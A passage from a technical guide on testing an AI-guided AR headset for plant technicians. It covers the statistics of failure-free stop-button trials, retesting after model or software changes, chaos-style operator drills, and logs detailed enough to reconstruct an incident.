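Suppose the mechanical finger presses stop 3,000 times and the guidance disappears within 200 milliseconds every time. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the presses are independent, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%, because a higher rate would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. For any number of trials without a failure, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. One failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%. If engineers then repair the cause, they have to start counting again.

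The bound applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose the stop always fails in battery-saving mode, which the testers never switched on. If headsets spend 2% of their working time in that mode, about 2% of real stops will fail, 20 times the supposed upper bound of 0.1%. Another million presses in normal mode wouldn't reveal the fault. If the testers instead divide the 3,000 presses equally among ten conditions and see no failures, the bound for each condition is about 1%.

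Testing a system at two extremes doesn't necessarily show how it behaves between them. When Saha and Absur cut off the motion sensor for a quarter of a second, half a second and one second, the average errors were 0.18, 151 and 59 metres. Someone who tested only the shortest and longest cutoffs would have missed the worst result.

The presses may not be independent even under the right conditions. If testers press the buttons of 30 headsets 100 times each, they learn a lot about those 30 buttons. But if the most likely fault is a badly fitted connector, they have tested only 30 connectors, and the upper bound for faulty headsets is 9.5%. By the same calculation, if all 15 participants in a small trial respond correctly, as many as 18% of the wider group could still fail.

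Testing alone also can't establish very low failure rates. At one press every ten seconds, 3,000 presses take a little over eight hours. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million presses, or nearly a year. For rates that low, engineers need a stop mechanism simple enough to analyse completely, and preferably an independent backup.

### Testing again after an update

A better AI model may not handle faults any better. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compared two models from the same family, one six times the size of the other, in agents whose software tools failed. The faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score. The results suggest that the software around the model matters more than the model's size. These agents did not involve overlays, but the finding is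 a good reason to repeat the fault plan after every change of model.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| AI model or its instructions | Wrong steps, shortened messages, reply times against the lease, false alarms, handoff summaries |
| Compositor or operating system | Everything, including the 3,000 stops |
| Tracking software or cameras | Registration, sensor faults, return from text to arrows |
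| Button, screens or battery | Optical timing, latch after power loss, pass-through view |
| Plant network | Delays, reordering, a lost connection during a handoff |

Earlier test results for the stop remain useful when the agent changes if the stop runs in a small program that rarely changes. If the stop shares code with the agent, any agent update could break it.

A model in a data centre can change without any update to the headset, so the plant should require a fixed version, and the agent should send its version number with every instruction. If the number changes unexpectedly, the headset can stay in checklist mode until someone has repeated the tests.

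### Operator drills

*Designing a Custom Chaos Engineering Framework for Enhanced System Resilience at Softtech* (2025) describes "game days", on which software teams trigger failures on purpose and practise their response. The water works could turn its harmless practice job for the reduced modes into such a drill by also having the technician stop the guidance and name the unverified valves. The remote expert should take part too, because both people in a handoff need to know what to do.

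Early drills can be announced and later ones unannounced, but neither kind should be run on a pressurised pump. Staff should treat every failure as real until the trainer says otherwise, because frequent drills could teach them to assume that a real failure is only practice.

### Logs that can reconstruct an incident

After an injury, investigators need to know what the technician saw, why she saw it and what she did next. For each instruction, the headset should record the text, the position of any arrow, the sender, the session number, the capture time of the evidence, and when the instruction appeared and disappeared. It should also log the current mode, the registration error, every press of the stop button and the software versions. With the drawing commands and head positions, investigators could recreate the overlay without hours of video. They still couldn't be sure that the screen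 had displayed it, so the optical tests matter too.

Clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. If the data centre's clock is half a second behind the headset's, a message that the agent sent just after the stop appears to come before it. The headset should regularly log the difference between its clock and the others. It should also save a record of each stop immediately, not at the next routine write, because the technician may pull out the battery a moment later.

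Testers can use the fault plan to test the log. After each run, they give the log to an engineer who wasn't present and ask her what failed, when it failed and what was on the display. They compare her answers with the fault injector's own log and the camera recording. If she can't tell a frozen agent from a lost network in a test, she is unlikely to do better after a real accident.
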